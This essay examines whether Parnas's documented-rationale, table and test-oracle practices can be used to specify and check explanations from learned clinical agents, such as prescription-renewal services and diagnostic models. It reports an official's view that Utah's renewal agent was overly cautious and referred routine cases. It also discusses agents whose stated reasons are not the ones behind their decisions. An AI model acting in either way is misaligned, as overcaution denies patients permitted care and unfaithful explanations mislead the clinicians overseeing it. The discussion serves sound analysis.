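# Documented Rationale as a Software Requirement, and Whether the Practice Transfers to Learned Clinical Agents

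## Documented rationale and learned clinical agents: the basic ideas

Engineers who build software for reactors, aircraft and medical devices usually write down what a program must do before they build it, and many also record why they designed it as they did. In the tradition of the software engineer David Parnas, these documents are products in their own right, which other engineers review. A learned clinical agent is software that diagnoses, recommends or acts in patient care by a rule that a computer derived from data and no engineer wrote down. Many such agents output a reason with each decision, but it is an open question whether engineers can specify and check those reasons as strictly as the rest of a safety-critical program.

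### A refused prescription

Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes asks an online service to renew her metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar. The service's agent refuses, and the reason given on her screen is that her last blood test showed raised creatinine, which may mean her kidneys are clearing the drug too slowly. The message says she should see a doctor first.

The case is invented, but services like it exist. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run an AI service in Utah that renews about 190 drugs, under a state program that waives certain rules so companies can test new technology. The patient picks a medicine, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the service can renew only what a licensed provider has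 already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The kidney problem is also realistic, since the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists creatinine among the laboratory values that matter for metformin, and new chronic kidney disease among the diagnoses a patient may not volunteer.

From January through September, Utah's service received 2,317 renewal requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the agent had been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. A doctor who receives such a case would want to know why the agent passed it on. A wrong reason could lead her to look for kidney disease that the patient does not have, or distract her from the real problem.

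Testing the refusal itself is fairly easy. A tester needs a written statement of when the service must refuse, but doesn't need to look inside the agent. Suppose the service must refuse metformin when the patient's estimated kidney filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from creatinine, is below 30 mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface (the level below which the US label rules out the drug). The tester feeds in a thousand patient records, with rates on both sides of 30, and counts the wrong answers. Doctronic's own headline figure, 97% agreement with human doctors, also measures decisions.

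The reason is harder to test. The tester can check whether the creatinine was raised, and a doctor can judge whether a raised value would be good grounds for refusing. Both checks could pass even if the agent refused because of the patient's age or the wording of one of her answers, and then produced a reason that happened to fit her record. Such a reason lacks what researchers call faithfulness. A more basic difficulty is that someone would first have to write down what a correct reason must contain.

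### Requirements, specifications and checks

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or be, and engineers judge the finished system against it. The metformin rule is a functional requirement because it specifies which output must follow from which input. A non-functional requirement sets a quality that the whole system must have, such as answering within five seconds or keeping medical records confidential. The line between the two is not always clear. "Every refusal must name the laboratory value behind it" looks functional because the explanation is an output, but "a nurse must be able to understand the explanation" looks non-functional.

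A specification describes the required behavior precisely enough that one person can build from it and another can test against it without talking to each other. "Refuse when kidney function is poor" is a requirement, but nobody could test it without asking what "poor" means. "Refuse when the most recent filtration rate from the past twelve months is below 30, and refer the patient to a clinician if there is no such result" comes much closer to a specification. The instruction for missing results matters as much as the number, because lacking a recent blood test is ordinary and two programmers might handle it differently.

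Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, by running tests, reading the code or proving a property mathematically. Engineers distinguish it from validation, which means checking whether the specification describes the right system. A renewal service could pass every test of the threshold and still harm patients if 30 were the wrong number.

Software is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill someone. The usual examples are reactor shutdown systems, flight controls and radiotherapy machines, but prescription renewal also belongs in this category, though it looks clerical by comparison. Utah's list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer, as the chair of the state's medical board pointed out to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*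 that 11 members of the board asked the state in March to halt the program, citing side effects and drug interactions.

### Three things called "rationale"

The word "rationale" covers three different things, and the question of whether engineers can document it has a different answer for each.

Design rationale is the designers' reasons for a choice, along with the alternatives they rejected. A note in the renewal project might record that the team set the limit at 30 rather than 45 because 45 would have sent too many stable patients to doctors. Such a note concerns the system as a whole, and the team can write it before the first patient arrives.

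A decision rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the system follows, whether or not anyone has written it down. A case explanation is a statement the system generates about why it gave a particular output for a particular patient, like the sentence about creatinine on the woman's screen.

| | Conventional program | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Design rationale | The engineer can write it down | The developer can write it down: why these training data, this model, this alarm threshold |
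| Decision rule | The engineer writes it, then programs it | Training produces it; the developer can store it and run it, but usually cannot state it in clinical terms |
| Case explanation | The program can report which written rule applied, and to which values | The system generates a text or a ranking of inputs, whose link to the decision rule needs separate evidence |

In a conventional program, the design note gives the reasons for the rule, the rule produces the refusal, and the explanation can quote the rule. Learning from data replaces the written rule with a file of numbers called parameters. The file contains the whole learned rule, and anyone who has it can run it, but it does not state the rule in terms of creatinine, age and diagnosis that a doctor could read and dispute. The developers' design notes may explain very well why the team trained on one hospital's records, but they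 do not tell the doctor why the agent refused this woman.

An explanation requirement specifies what the explanation of a case must contain, who it is for, and how someone will check it. Writing one for a conventional program is almost trivial ("quote the rule and the values"), but with a learned system it is unclear what the checker should compare the explanation with.

Services often combine rule-based software with learned models. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the prescription renewals as "guideline-based," and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists automatic escalation to a physician among the safeguards. A service may therefore use written rules for some decisions and a learned model for others, and an engineer would have to check whether each part's rule is written down.

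### Where the decision rule sits

The simplest learned clinical agent is a risk predictor. Developers collect past patient records, label each one with what happened to the patient, and adjust a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model turns a record *x* into a risk *p(x)* between 0 and 1, and an alert goes off when *p(x)* reaches a threshold *t*. COMPOSER, for example, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from structured hospital data such as laboratory values and vital signs. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* presents a newer version in which a language model also processes the clinical notes to help distinguish sepsis from conditions that mimic it.

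A risk predictor's decision rule consists of a function *p* and a threshold *t*. People choose *t*, so they can write it down and defend it. They can do the same for *p* only if the model is very simple, such as a weighted sum of a few measurements.

A risk predictor leaves the choice of treatment to the clinician. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the predictor's question, "what will happen?", with the question for a treatment policy, "what should be done?" Developers train such policies by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) gives the standard account, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. By trial and error, without being told which action is correct, the agent learns a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that makes the total reward over time as large as possible.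 In sepsis, the state is the patient's condition, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. The actions are doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward may combine short-term changes in a severity score with whether the patient ultimately survives.

One widely used method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, and corrects the estimate after every step:

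*Q(s, a)* ← *Q(s, a)* + α [ *r* + γ max *Q(s′, a′)* − *Q(s, a)* ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the state that followed, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and the new estimate from the latest step. α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. After training, the policy picks the action with the highest *Q* in the patient's current state.

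If the list of states is finite, *Q* is a table that can be printed. The "AI Clinician" of 2018, an early and much-discussed system that learned sepsis dosing from the records of intensive-care patients, used a finite list of states. Even when printed, such a table falls far short of a documented rule, because its states are groups of patients that an algorithm found similar, without clinical names, and the only reason given for more fluid is that the number in that cell was the highest. Many later systems replace the table with a neural network, so there is no table to print. Perera and colleagues regard the opacity of many such models as a considerable barrier to clinical use.

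The developers of a treatment policy do write its reward. Rewarding survival rather than blood pressure over the next hour is a design choice, and a reviewer can challenge the reasons for it. What the policy learns also depends on the data. Training on old records avoids experimenting on patients, but Perera and colleagues caution that a policy that appears to beat doctors in retrospective simulations may only be a complex imitation of flawed past practice.

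A language-model agent works in a more familiar way, by asking questions and ordering tests before it commits to a diagnosis. DxDirector-7B, the subject of *DxDirector*, starts with only a patient's vague complaint. The agent's decision rule is partly in the language model's parameters and partly in instructions that its developers wrote in ordinary English. Those instructions look like documentation, and a reviewer can read them, but they record what the developers asked for, and the model may not follow them. Language-model agents can also produce fluent reasons at every step without any extra tool, so case explanations are very easy to obtain, but their fluency is not evidence that the stated reasons drove the decision.

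### What such an agent can do: the MAI-DxO study

Microsoft's diagnostic agent, MAI-DxO, gives a language model unusually explicit instructions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading candidates. A third argues against the current favorite, a fourth vetoes expensive tests of little value, and a fifth checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

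To test the agent, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive simulations. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when someone specifically requests it. If the file lacks a requested result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because in early trials the answer "not available" had given a clue that the request was off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Another model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

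The current results came out on October 22, 2026, in a *Science* paper and in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the 304 very hard cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the agent scored 80% and physicians 47%. The agent also had lower diagnostic costs than the physicians, according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

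These gaps are large, but the smaller one, on the emergency cases, is probably the better guide to everyday practice. The study compared the agent with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and simulated cases cannot show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently.

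The judge's rubric in the 2025 paper has no criterion for the reasons behind a diagnosis, so an agent that named the right disease on bad grounds would receive full marks. Physicians wrote the rubric, which covers the disease, its cause, its site in the body, and how specific and complete the diagnosis is. The diagnosis also had a reference answer, and the researchers checked the judge against physicians' grading of 56 diagnoses by the agent and 56 by humans. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for the agent's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'.

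## How Parnas's documents specify a system and how they are checked

The rubric for MAI-DxO defined a correct diagnosis but left out the reasons for it. Starting in the late 1970s, Parnas and his colleagues worked on a similar task for programs, which was to specify correct behavior precisely enough for a tester or another program to check. They also had designers write down the reasons for their choices. They tested the behavior but relied on people to review the reasons.

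### Faking a rational design process

*A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) described an ideal in which programmers derive a program from its requirements, as mathematicians derive theorems from axioms. Parnas and Clements thought nobody had ever developed a system this way and probably nobody would. Customers rarely know exactly what they want, and cannot pass on everything they do know. Programmers discover other facts only during programming, and some invalidate earlier decisions. Even a team with all the facts could not keep every detail in mind, and people make mistakes anyway. Requirements change for outside reasons during the work. Designers also bring favorite ideas from other projects, and managers encourage them to reuse software that is good enough but not what they would have written for the job.

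A team building a prescription renewal service would probably face most of these problems. For example, it might discover halfway through that some laboratories report good kidney function only as ">60", which breaks a rule that requires an exact figure.

Parnas and Clements proposed following the ideal process as closely as possible and writing the documents it would have produced. They called this faking the process. If information is not yet available, the team notes the gap where the information belongs and designs the rest expecting that part to change. No decision counts as made until it is in the documents. When someone changes the program, the team rewrites every affected document as if the new design had been the original one.

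The pretense helps designers who feel overwhelmed by a large project see what to work on next, and it lets outsiders review progress against a known list of documents. Parnas and Clements thought that only a mind-reader could manage the project without such a list and criteria for each item on it.

They compared their policy with the way mathematicians publish. The first proof of a theorem is often convoluted, and simpler ones follow as people understand the problem better. Mathematicians publish the simple proof because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how someone discovered it. Readers of software documents likewise want to understand the program rather than follow the history of its development.

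Parnas and Clements departed from mathematical practice on one point by recording every design alternative they had considered and rejected, with their reasons for considering and rejecting it. Published proofs normally omit failed attempts. Parnas and Clements expected designers to need these notes within months or even hours, and maintainers to need them years later.

This weakens the comparison with proofs, which a reader can check line by line without trusting the author. A reader of a design note, such as the renewal team's note on why it rejected a threshold of 45, can judge whether the stated reason is good but has to trust that it was the team's actual reason.

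### What each document contains

Parnas and Clements divided a large program into modules, each small enough that the team could discard and rewrite it if its programmer left. Their documents describe the system's external behavior first, then its internal structure.

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Requirements document | Everything a programmer needs to know to write software the customer will accept, and no more |
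| Module guide | The responsibilities of each module, and the design decisions that it hides from the others |
| Module interface specification | The programs in a module that other modules may call, with their parameters, visible effects, time limits and undesired events |
| Uses hierarchy | A grid showing which programs depend on which others to work correctly |
| Module design document | The module's internal data, the effect of each program on them, and an argument that the design meets the interface specification |

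The requirements document has separate sections for the computer, its connections to the outside world, the value of each output, timing, accuracy, likely changes, and what to do when something goes wrong. Parnas and Clements complained that most requirements documents omit the last topic and leave that decision to the programmer. Ideally the users would write the document, but few can, so developers usually draft it and users review and approve it.

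Two of the acceptance criteria are that every statement in the document must hold for all acceptable products, and that any product satisfying every statement must be acceptable. The first rules out requiring a favored implementation when others would be acceptable, and the second rules out leaving a requirement unwritten. For a renewal service, "use a neural network" would violate the first criterion, and failing to mention missing blood tests would violate the second.

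The document covers outputs in more detail than inputs. Parnas and Clements wrote that if the outputs are correct, "nobody will mind if the inputs are not even read." That seems right for an aircraft display. But a doctor who learned that an agent had refused metformin without reading the kidney result would probably mind, even if the refusal was correct.

In Parnas and Clements's method, writers first list the questions that a document must answer, and they put each fact in exactly one place. Special brackets mark each defined term, so a simple program can find terms that have no definition. Parnas and Clements blamed much bad documentation on late writing. By the end of a project, its members take the major decisions for granted and record only the small details that they expect to forget. Parnas repeated this complaint 25 years later in *Precise Documentation* (2011), contrasting software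 developers with other engineers, who write much of their documentation before and during the work.

### The four-variable model

The requirements document needs a mathematical model to keep it complete and consistent. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, gave the fullest account of that model, which engineers now call the four-variable model. It starts from four groups of quantities:

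- **Monitored quantities** (*m*) are the things in the world that the system should measure.
- **Controlled quantities** (*c*) are the things in the world that the system should influence.
- **Inputs** (*i*) are the values that actually reach the computer.
- **Outputs** (*o*) are the values that the computer sends out.

Each quantity is a function of time, so the model can express delays and deadlines as well as single values. Five relations connect the quantities. A relation is a set of pairs that may pair one value with several others. A function is a relation that pairs each value with exactly one other.

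For the metformin service, let *m* be the kidney filtration rate a laboratory would estimate today, and let *c* be the amount of metformin the pharmacy dispenses on the service's authority.

| Relation | Connects | Pairs it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | *m* and *c* | What nature and existing systems allow | A filtration rate is never negative; the pharmacy's own software releases at most a 90-day supply |
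| REQ | *m* and *c* | What a correct system may bring about | No metformin while the rate is below 30 |
| IN | *m* and *i* | Inputs that may occur, given the monitored quantities | The record holds the latest test result, which may be months old |
| SOF | *i* and *o* | Outputs that the software may produce from those inputs | The program's decision for each record |
| OUT | *o* and *c* | Effects that may follow from the outputs | An approval reaches the pharmacy, which dispenses the drug |

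Parnas and Madey first ask whether the requirements are feasible. REQ must cover every history of the monitored quantities that NAT allows, and for each history it must permit at least one behavior that NAT also permits. Feasibility in this sense doesn't guarantee that anyone can build the system.

The software is acceptable if

NAT ∩ (IN · SOF · OUT) ⊆ REQ

The dots chain the relations together, linking anything that might happen in the world, through the input devices, the software and the output devices, to every result that might come out. The software is acceptable if REQ permits all of these results except those that nature rules out. When all the relations are functions, this reduces to REQ(*m*) = OUT(SOF(IN(*m*))) for every *m* that nature allows. Parnas and Madey also require SOF to cover every possible input. Otherwise a program that never answered would pass, since it would never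 produce a forbidden result.

Suppose a patient's rate was 48 at her last test, eight months ago, and kidney disease has since brought it down to 28. The record still shows 48, so the program approves the renewal and the pharmacy dispenses the drug. The program has followed its rule, but the pair "28, dispensed" is not in REQ, so the software is unacceptable. Better programming could fix this only by refusing everyone whose old result was 48. The engineers instead have to choose openly between requiring a fresh test, which changes IN, and relaxing REQ to allow renewals based on any test from the past twelve months.

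The acceptability condition does not constrain the software when a device is broken, because IN and OUT describe only working devices. Engineers can add weaker versions of the relations for such cases. For example, if the connection to the laboratory fails, a fallback requirement might be to send every request to a clinician.

Requirements writers describe NAT, REQ, IN and OUT. Software designers determine SOF and verify that the condition holds. The documents still contain some ordinary language, because only words or diagrams can connect a symbol such as *m* to a real kidney.

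None of the five relations contains a reason. An engineer could still treat the message on the patient's screen as a controlled quantity, because Parnas and Madey count the readings on a user's display among the quantities in the world. REQ could then require the message to cite the kidney result whenever the rate is below 30. But a program could satisfy this requirement even if it refused for another reason.

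### A Parnas table for metformin

Most functions software engineers need to describe jump from one value to another at many points, and a formula full of nested conditions is hard to read. Parnas and Madey found that tables worked better. In a Parnas table, the conditions cover every case exactly once, and each cell gives the result for one combination of conditions.

The metformin thresholds come from labeling changes that the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), required. The FDA rules out the drug at estimated filtration rates below 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. If a patient's rate falls below 45 while she is taking metformin, the FDA advises her doctor to weigh the benefits and risks of continuing, and to stop the drug if the rate falls below 30. It also advises doctors to measure the rate before prescribing metformin and at least once a year afterwards. The brand-name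 label in Guideline Central's *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE (GLUCOPHAGE XR,GLUCOPHAGE) Drug Information* has the same thresholds, as does the generic label in NDC List's *Metformin Tablet, Extended Release*.

The same changes replaced creatinine alone with the estimated filtration rate, which also accounts for factors such as age and sex. A message that cites only raised creatinine, as in the invented refusal, therefore gives a weaker reason than one that cites the rate.

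Let *e* be the patient's most recent estimated rate from the past twelve months. This table gives the result of the kidney check for software that handles both new prescriptions and renewals:

| Request | No *e* on record | *e* < 30 | 30 ≤ *e* < 45 | *e* ≥ 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prescription | Test first | Refuse | Refuse | Proceed |
| Renewal | Refer to clinician | Refuse | Refer to clinician | Proceed |

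"Proceed" means only that kidney function is no obstacle. The label lists other contraindications, such as metabolic acidosis, and they need their own tables. A refused renewal doesn't stop a patient from taking the tablets she has left, and any message to her doctor also needs its own table, because each table specifies one output.

The columns are complete because the record either has no value for *e* or has one that is below 30, at least 30 but below 45, or at least 45. They do not overlap because a missing value excludes the other three columns, and no number falls in two of these ranges. Since every request is either new or a renewal, each one falls into exactly one of the eight cells.

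The proof depends on definitions outside the table. The team has to decide whether a patient who stopped metformin two years ago and wants it again is asking for a renewal. A laboratory result of ">60" is neither missing nor an exact number, so the team must state that it belongs in the last column. The program must also distinguish missing results from numeric ones, as the table does. If a programmer stores missing results as 0, the software will treat patients without a blood test as if their kidneys had failed.

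Completeness does not guarantee correctness. If a typing error turns 45 into 450, the value falls in the table's last column and the software proceeds. The requirements document should rule out impossible values in its section on undesired events.

Filling in the table also requires a decision that the label leaves open. The label's range for new prescriptions, "between 30 – 45", may or may not include exactly 45, while its wording for patients already on the drug refers to a rate below 45. The table puts 45 in the last column for both kinds of request. Following Parnas and Clements's policy, the team would also record the alternative it rejected: "We considered treating 45 as too low for new prescriptions, which is the more cautious reading. We rejected this because the two rows would then need different boundaries, and programmers would be likely to confuse them." A doctor might well find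 that reason inadequate, but the note would let her find the decision and object to it.

### From the table to a test oracle

A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether an observed output is acceptable. Often the oracle is a person who looks at each result, which is slow and tiring. The metformin table can replace that person. The oracle finds the cell for a given request and value of *e*, then compares it with the program's output. For a renewal with a rate of 38, the cell contains "refer to clinician", so the test fails if the program answers "proceed".

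If laboratories report whole numbers, ten tests cover every cell and both sides of each boundary. They use the values 29, 30, 44 and 45 and a missing value, each for a new prescription and a renewal. These tests would miss some faults, such as an error that occurs only at 37. But once the oracle exists, running ten thousand more tests takes hardly any human work.

*Using Test Oracles Generated from Program Documentation* (Peters and Parnas, 1998) describes an algorithm that generates a test oracle from a program's mathematical documentation, including its tables. The oracle checks whether each pair of input and output belongs to the documented relation. This is more flexible than comparing outputs with a stored list of answers, because a relation can allow several correct outputs. For example, if a service must book a follow-up within 30 days, any date in that period should pass.

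Peters and Parnas used their tool to help test part of a commercial network management application. They found that the oracles could detect errors effectively and made judging test results much faster and more accurate than doing it by hand. They were testing their own method on a single application, but the result is plausible because computers are generally better than people at comparing outputs with a table.

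Parnas and Madey called the method of writing precise documents useful but very time consuming, and did not expect it to become fully practical without better tools. Later work at the US Naval Research Laboratory supplied some of these tools. In *How to Fake a Rational Design Process using the SCR Method*, Bharadwaj (2003) proposed writing most of Parnas and Clements's documents in a notation that software can check for consistency and use to generate parts of the program.

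An oracle contains any mistake in its table, such as a wrong limit, so testing against the table will not reveal it. Finding such mistakes requires people who know about kidneys.

### Reviews that make people use the document

Useful criticism from such people is hard to get. Parnas and Weiss (1985) described the usual review in *Active Design Reviews*. The design team sent out a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead, often to administrators with no training in software, who read what they could. At the meeting, the designers gave a tutorial, and a general discussion followed. No one was responsible for any particular part, and reviewers who had understood little could avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet.

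Parnas and Weiss replaced the large meeting with questionnaires that reviewers could answer only by studying and using the document, which sometimes meant writing a small program with the functions it described. They asked reviewers which assumptions showed that a function could be implemented as described, because a reviewer could quickly answer yes to "Is there an assumption that justifies this function?" without looking for one. For the metformin table, a question in this style would be "Which cell applies to a new patient with a rate of 45, and which sentence of the label supports it?" A reviewer who tried to answer would find the ambiguity.

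Parnas and Weiss developed the review technique while rebuilding the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft, and they divided the reviewing by expertise. People who knew the aircraft's devices, who didn't have to be programmers, checked whether the designers' assumptions would hold for any likely replacement device. Programmers with logical minds checked whether the assumptions and the functions were consistent. Parnas and Weiss thought that knowing little about the specific devices might even help these programmers, presumably because they couldn't fill gaps from memory. The designers read the completed questionnaires, then met the reviewers individually or in small groups and could ask them to defend their answers. The discussion continued until both sides understood the issues, even if they still disagreed.

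To make this possible, designers listed their assumptions separately, although a careful reader could have worked them out from the rest of the design. For example, one module of the flight software contained a program that reported whether the system was in a given mode, and the designers listed the assumption that mode changes are instantaneous. If they had left it out, a reviewer comparing the list with the program should have asked what the program would report during a change. Parnas and Weiss described these lists as a record of the designer's intentions that reviewers could check the design against.

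They reported finding many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they gave no error counts and did not run both kinds of review on the same design.

### How far anyone tested the reasons

In Parnas and Clements's own projects, people systematically reviewed every document and separately tested the executable code. The texts describe several kinds of check, which become weaker as the documents shift from describing behavior to explaining reasons.

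| What the documents contain | How the team checks it |
|---|---|
| Required behavior | Tests with an oracle, or a mathematical proof that the software meets the requirement |
| The argument that a design meets its specification | Reviewers follow the argument, which may itself be mathematical |
| Assumptions behind the design | Specialists judge whether they are true, and other reviewers compare them with the functions |
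| Reasons for choosing one option and rejecting another | Reviewers read them, and have to justify accepting or rejecting the decision |

The assumption lists come closest to a test of rationale. Reviewers compared one written statement with another and could find a definite contradiction. They established that the design fitted the designers' stated intentions, but could not establish that these intentions had led to it.

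A team could test some reasons for rejecting an alternative much more directly. If the reason recorded in the design note is that a threshold of 45 would send too many stable patients to doctors, someone can count the patients with rates between 30 and 45 and find out how many appointments they would need. None of these texts requires such a count, and the tools did not provide one either. Bharadwaj's proposal automates checks on specified behavior and does not mention rejected alternatives.

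Nobody checked whether a recorded reason was the one that had persuaded the designers, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. When designers fake the process, their documents may even misrepresent how the design came about, as long as they describe the finished program accurately. Design rationale in this tradition therefore had to be clear, relevant and good enough to withstand a competent reviewer's questions, but it never had to be faithful in the sense that researchers now ask of a case explanation.

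This probably did little harm in conventional software, because maintainers did not depend on the design notes to find out what the program did. *Documentation for safety critical software* (Parnas and Courtois, 1993) illustrated the method on part of a reactor's safety system. Canada's nuclear regulator had followed the same method when it assessed the Darlington power station's shutdown software. An engineer who doubted a design note for such software could still read the rule in the tables and the code, and trace which condition had produced a particular output.

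## The argument over transfer: what can be specified when no rule is written down

Engineers can apply Parnas's method to a case explanation by treating it as an output with its own requirement. For a refused metformin renewal, the requirement might be that the message must give the patient's latest filtration rate, the date of the test and the limit of 30. A short program can compare those values with the record if the agent fills in a template. If the agent writes free text, someone first has to identify its claims, which introduces further errors.

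The property of the explanation that engineers want to guarantee determines whether they can also rule out poor reasons, and good reasons that played no part in the refusal.

### Three properties of an explanation

Factual accuracy means the explanation's statements about the patient are true. Justification means the reasons given would warrant the decision under accepted clinical practice. Faithfulness means the reasons given are the ones that determined the agent's decision.

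Suppose the agent refuses a renewal for a woman of 84 whose latest rate is 26. If the message gives her rate as 16, it is inaccurate, although a rate of 16 would also justify refusing. If the message gives her age as the reason, it is accurate but unjustified, because the metformin table contains no age limit. That message may still be faithful, and it would help engineers by revealing a fault. A message that gives her rate as 26 is accurate and justified, but it is faithful only if the rate determined the refusal.

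A checker can compare the statements with the patient's record and the reasons with the table. Justification is harder to judge where no table exists and doctors disagree. In *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards against false statements by AI systems, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) noted that AI scientists do not broadly agree on what counts as a good explanation, and that an explanation suited to a specialist may not suit a layperson. They saw more agreement on how to judge whether a statement is true. Accuracy is therefore probably the safest property to require, but it doesn't help a doctor much on its own. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that the focus on explanation in medical AI has led to neglect of justification.

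Requiring both accuracy and justification also constrains the decision somewhat because, as Evans and colleagues observed, it is hard to give true reasons for a false claim. An agent that refused a patient with a rate of 70 and no other contraindication would find no true reason for the refusal in her record.

### Why a single case cannot show faithfulness

One hypothetical agent, Agent K, refuses whenever the filtration rate is below 30, and another, Agent A, refuses whenever the patient is over 80. Both pass their refusals to the same text generator, which searches the patient's record for an accepted reason to refuse and puts it in the message.

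| Patient | Agent K | Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 84, rate 26 | Refuses, citing the rate | Refuses, citing the rate |
| Aged 84, rate 70 | Proceeds | Refuses |
| Aged 50, rate 26 | Refuses, citing the rate | Proceeds |

For the first patient, the two agents make the same decision and explain it in the same words. A checker who sees only the patient, the decision and the explanation must therefore give both agents the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. A panel of kidney specialists would do no better than a simple program, because the missing information is about the agent. The checker can still judge accuracy and justification from the record and the table, because neither depends on the agent's inner workings.

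The agents differ on the other two patients. A checker therefore has to test more cases or examine the agent's internals to establish faithfulness, and researchers who measure faithfulness use one method or the other.

Those two patients also show Agent A breaking the metformin table, so ordinary tests of its decisions would expose it. If an agent's decisions matched the table for every possible record, they would depend on the filtration rate exactly as the table does. A message citing the rate would then correctly identify the fact that could have changed the outcome, even if the agent's internal calculation looked nothing like the table. Faithfulness therefore matters least where engineers have a complete written rule and can test the decisions against it. It matters more for a sepsis predictor, because nobody can write the corresponding table, and a doctor who doubts an alarm has little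 except the reasons to judge it by.

### Four conditions for transfer

The way Parnas and his colleagues used their documents suggests four conditions under which his method would work for explanations from learned systems, though he never listed any himself.

| Condition | In Parnas's practice | For a case explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion fixed in advance | The team knows what each document must contain before anyone writes it | Clinicians and engineers agree on what a message must contain before they see the agent's messages |
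| A reference to compare against | Testers compare the program with its tables | The record serves for accuracy and a guideline for justification; for faithfulness, the reference is the agent's decision rule |
| An affordable check | Oracles compare outputs automatically, and reviewers answer focused questions | Templates are cheap to check, free text takes clinicians' time, and faithfulness takes extra runs or access to the model |
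| Documents kept in step with changes | After a change, the team rewrites every document the change affects | The developer repeats the checks whenever retraining changes the model |

Accuracy and justification can satisfy all four conditions, at least for decisions that a guideline covers. Faithfulness has difficulty meeting the second, because the reference exists only as a file of parameters that nobody can compare side by side with the explanation.

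The fourth condition is easy to underestimate. Parnas and Clements advised programmers against code comments that repeat the documentation, because each repetition is another place where the code and documents can become inconsistent. A case explanation doesn't go out of date in this way, since the agent generates a new one for each patient. But the evidence that its explanations are reliable goes out of date when developers retrain the model, which they may do far more often than a reactor's owners change its shutdown software.

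### The case for transfer and the case against

Parnas accepted reasons written after the decision, as long as they were good, and this favors transfer. It seems inconsistent to accept such reasons from designers but reject an agent's explanation because it came after the decision.

The other is that requirements describe behavior without regard to how the program produces it. A requirement of faithfulness therefore seems not to qualify. In the case of the 84-year-old woman, Agents K and A differ only in how they reached the refusal. The four-variable model does not distinguish them in her case either, because its acceptability condition checks each history of the world separately against what the requirements permit.

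An engineer could get around this with a requirement that covers several runs at once: "If the message cites only the filtration rate, then raising the rate to 45 or more and leaving the rest of the record unchanged must change the decision." This still describes behavior without mentioning the implementation. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties and know them mainly from security, where a typical one is that changing a secret must not change anything an outsider can see. The metformin version would force the agent to mention every independent ground for refusal. If a patient had both a low rate and metabolic acidosis, raising the rate alone would not change the decision, so a message that cited only the rate would fail the requirement.

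The case against transfer starts from the fact that Parnas's documents, once written, became the standard the code had to meet. Parnas and Clements described a requirements document that was still in use years after the software went into service. The testing organization chose its tests from the document, and engineers used it to settle what a change could affect. If the program and the document differed, someone had to correct one of them.

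Nobody holds an agent to its case explanations in this way. It could refuse one patient a renewal "because the rate is below 30" and the next day renew the prescription of another patient with the same rate, and nobody would notice the conflict in the log. Reviewers could also question a human designer about a document until they understood it. A language-model agent would answer such questions too, but it would generate the answers in the same way as the original explanation, so reviewers would need to check them in the same way.

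Engineers could give explanations some of this authority by treating each one as a rule and searching the log for decisions that contradict it. Agent A would soon fail this test, because its log would contain approvals for younger patients with rates below 30. The test works only if the explanation is specific enough to imply a rule, since no decision could contradict an explanation like "Several factors suggested caution."

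Evans and colleagues distinguished two kinds of explanation, and their distinction clarifies both arguments. A rationalizing explanation gives evidence or arguments for believing a claim, while a process explanation describes how the system came to make it, for example by finding it on Wikipedia. Evans and colleagues considered getting faithful process explanations from state-of-the-art systems a hard open problem.

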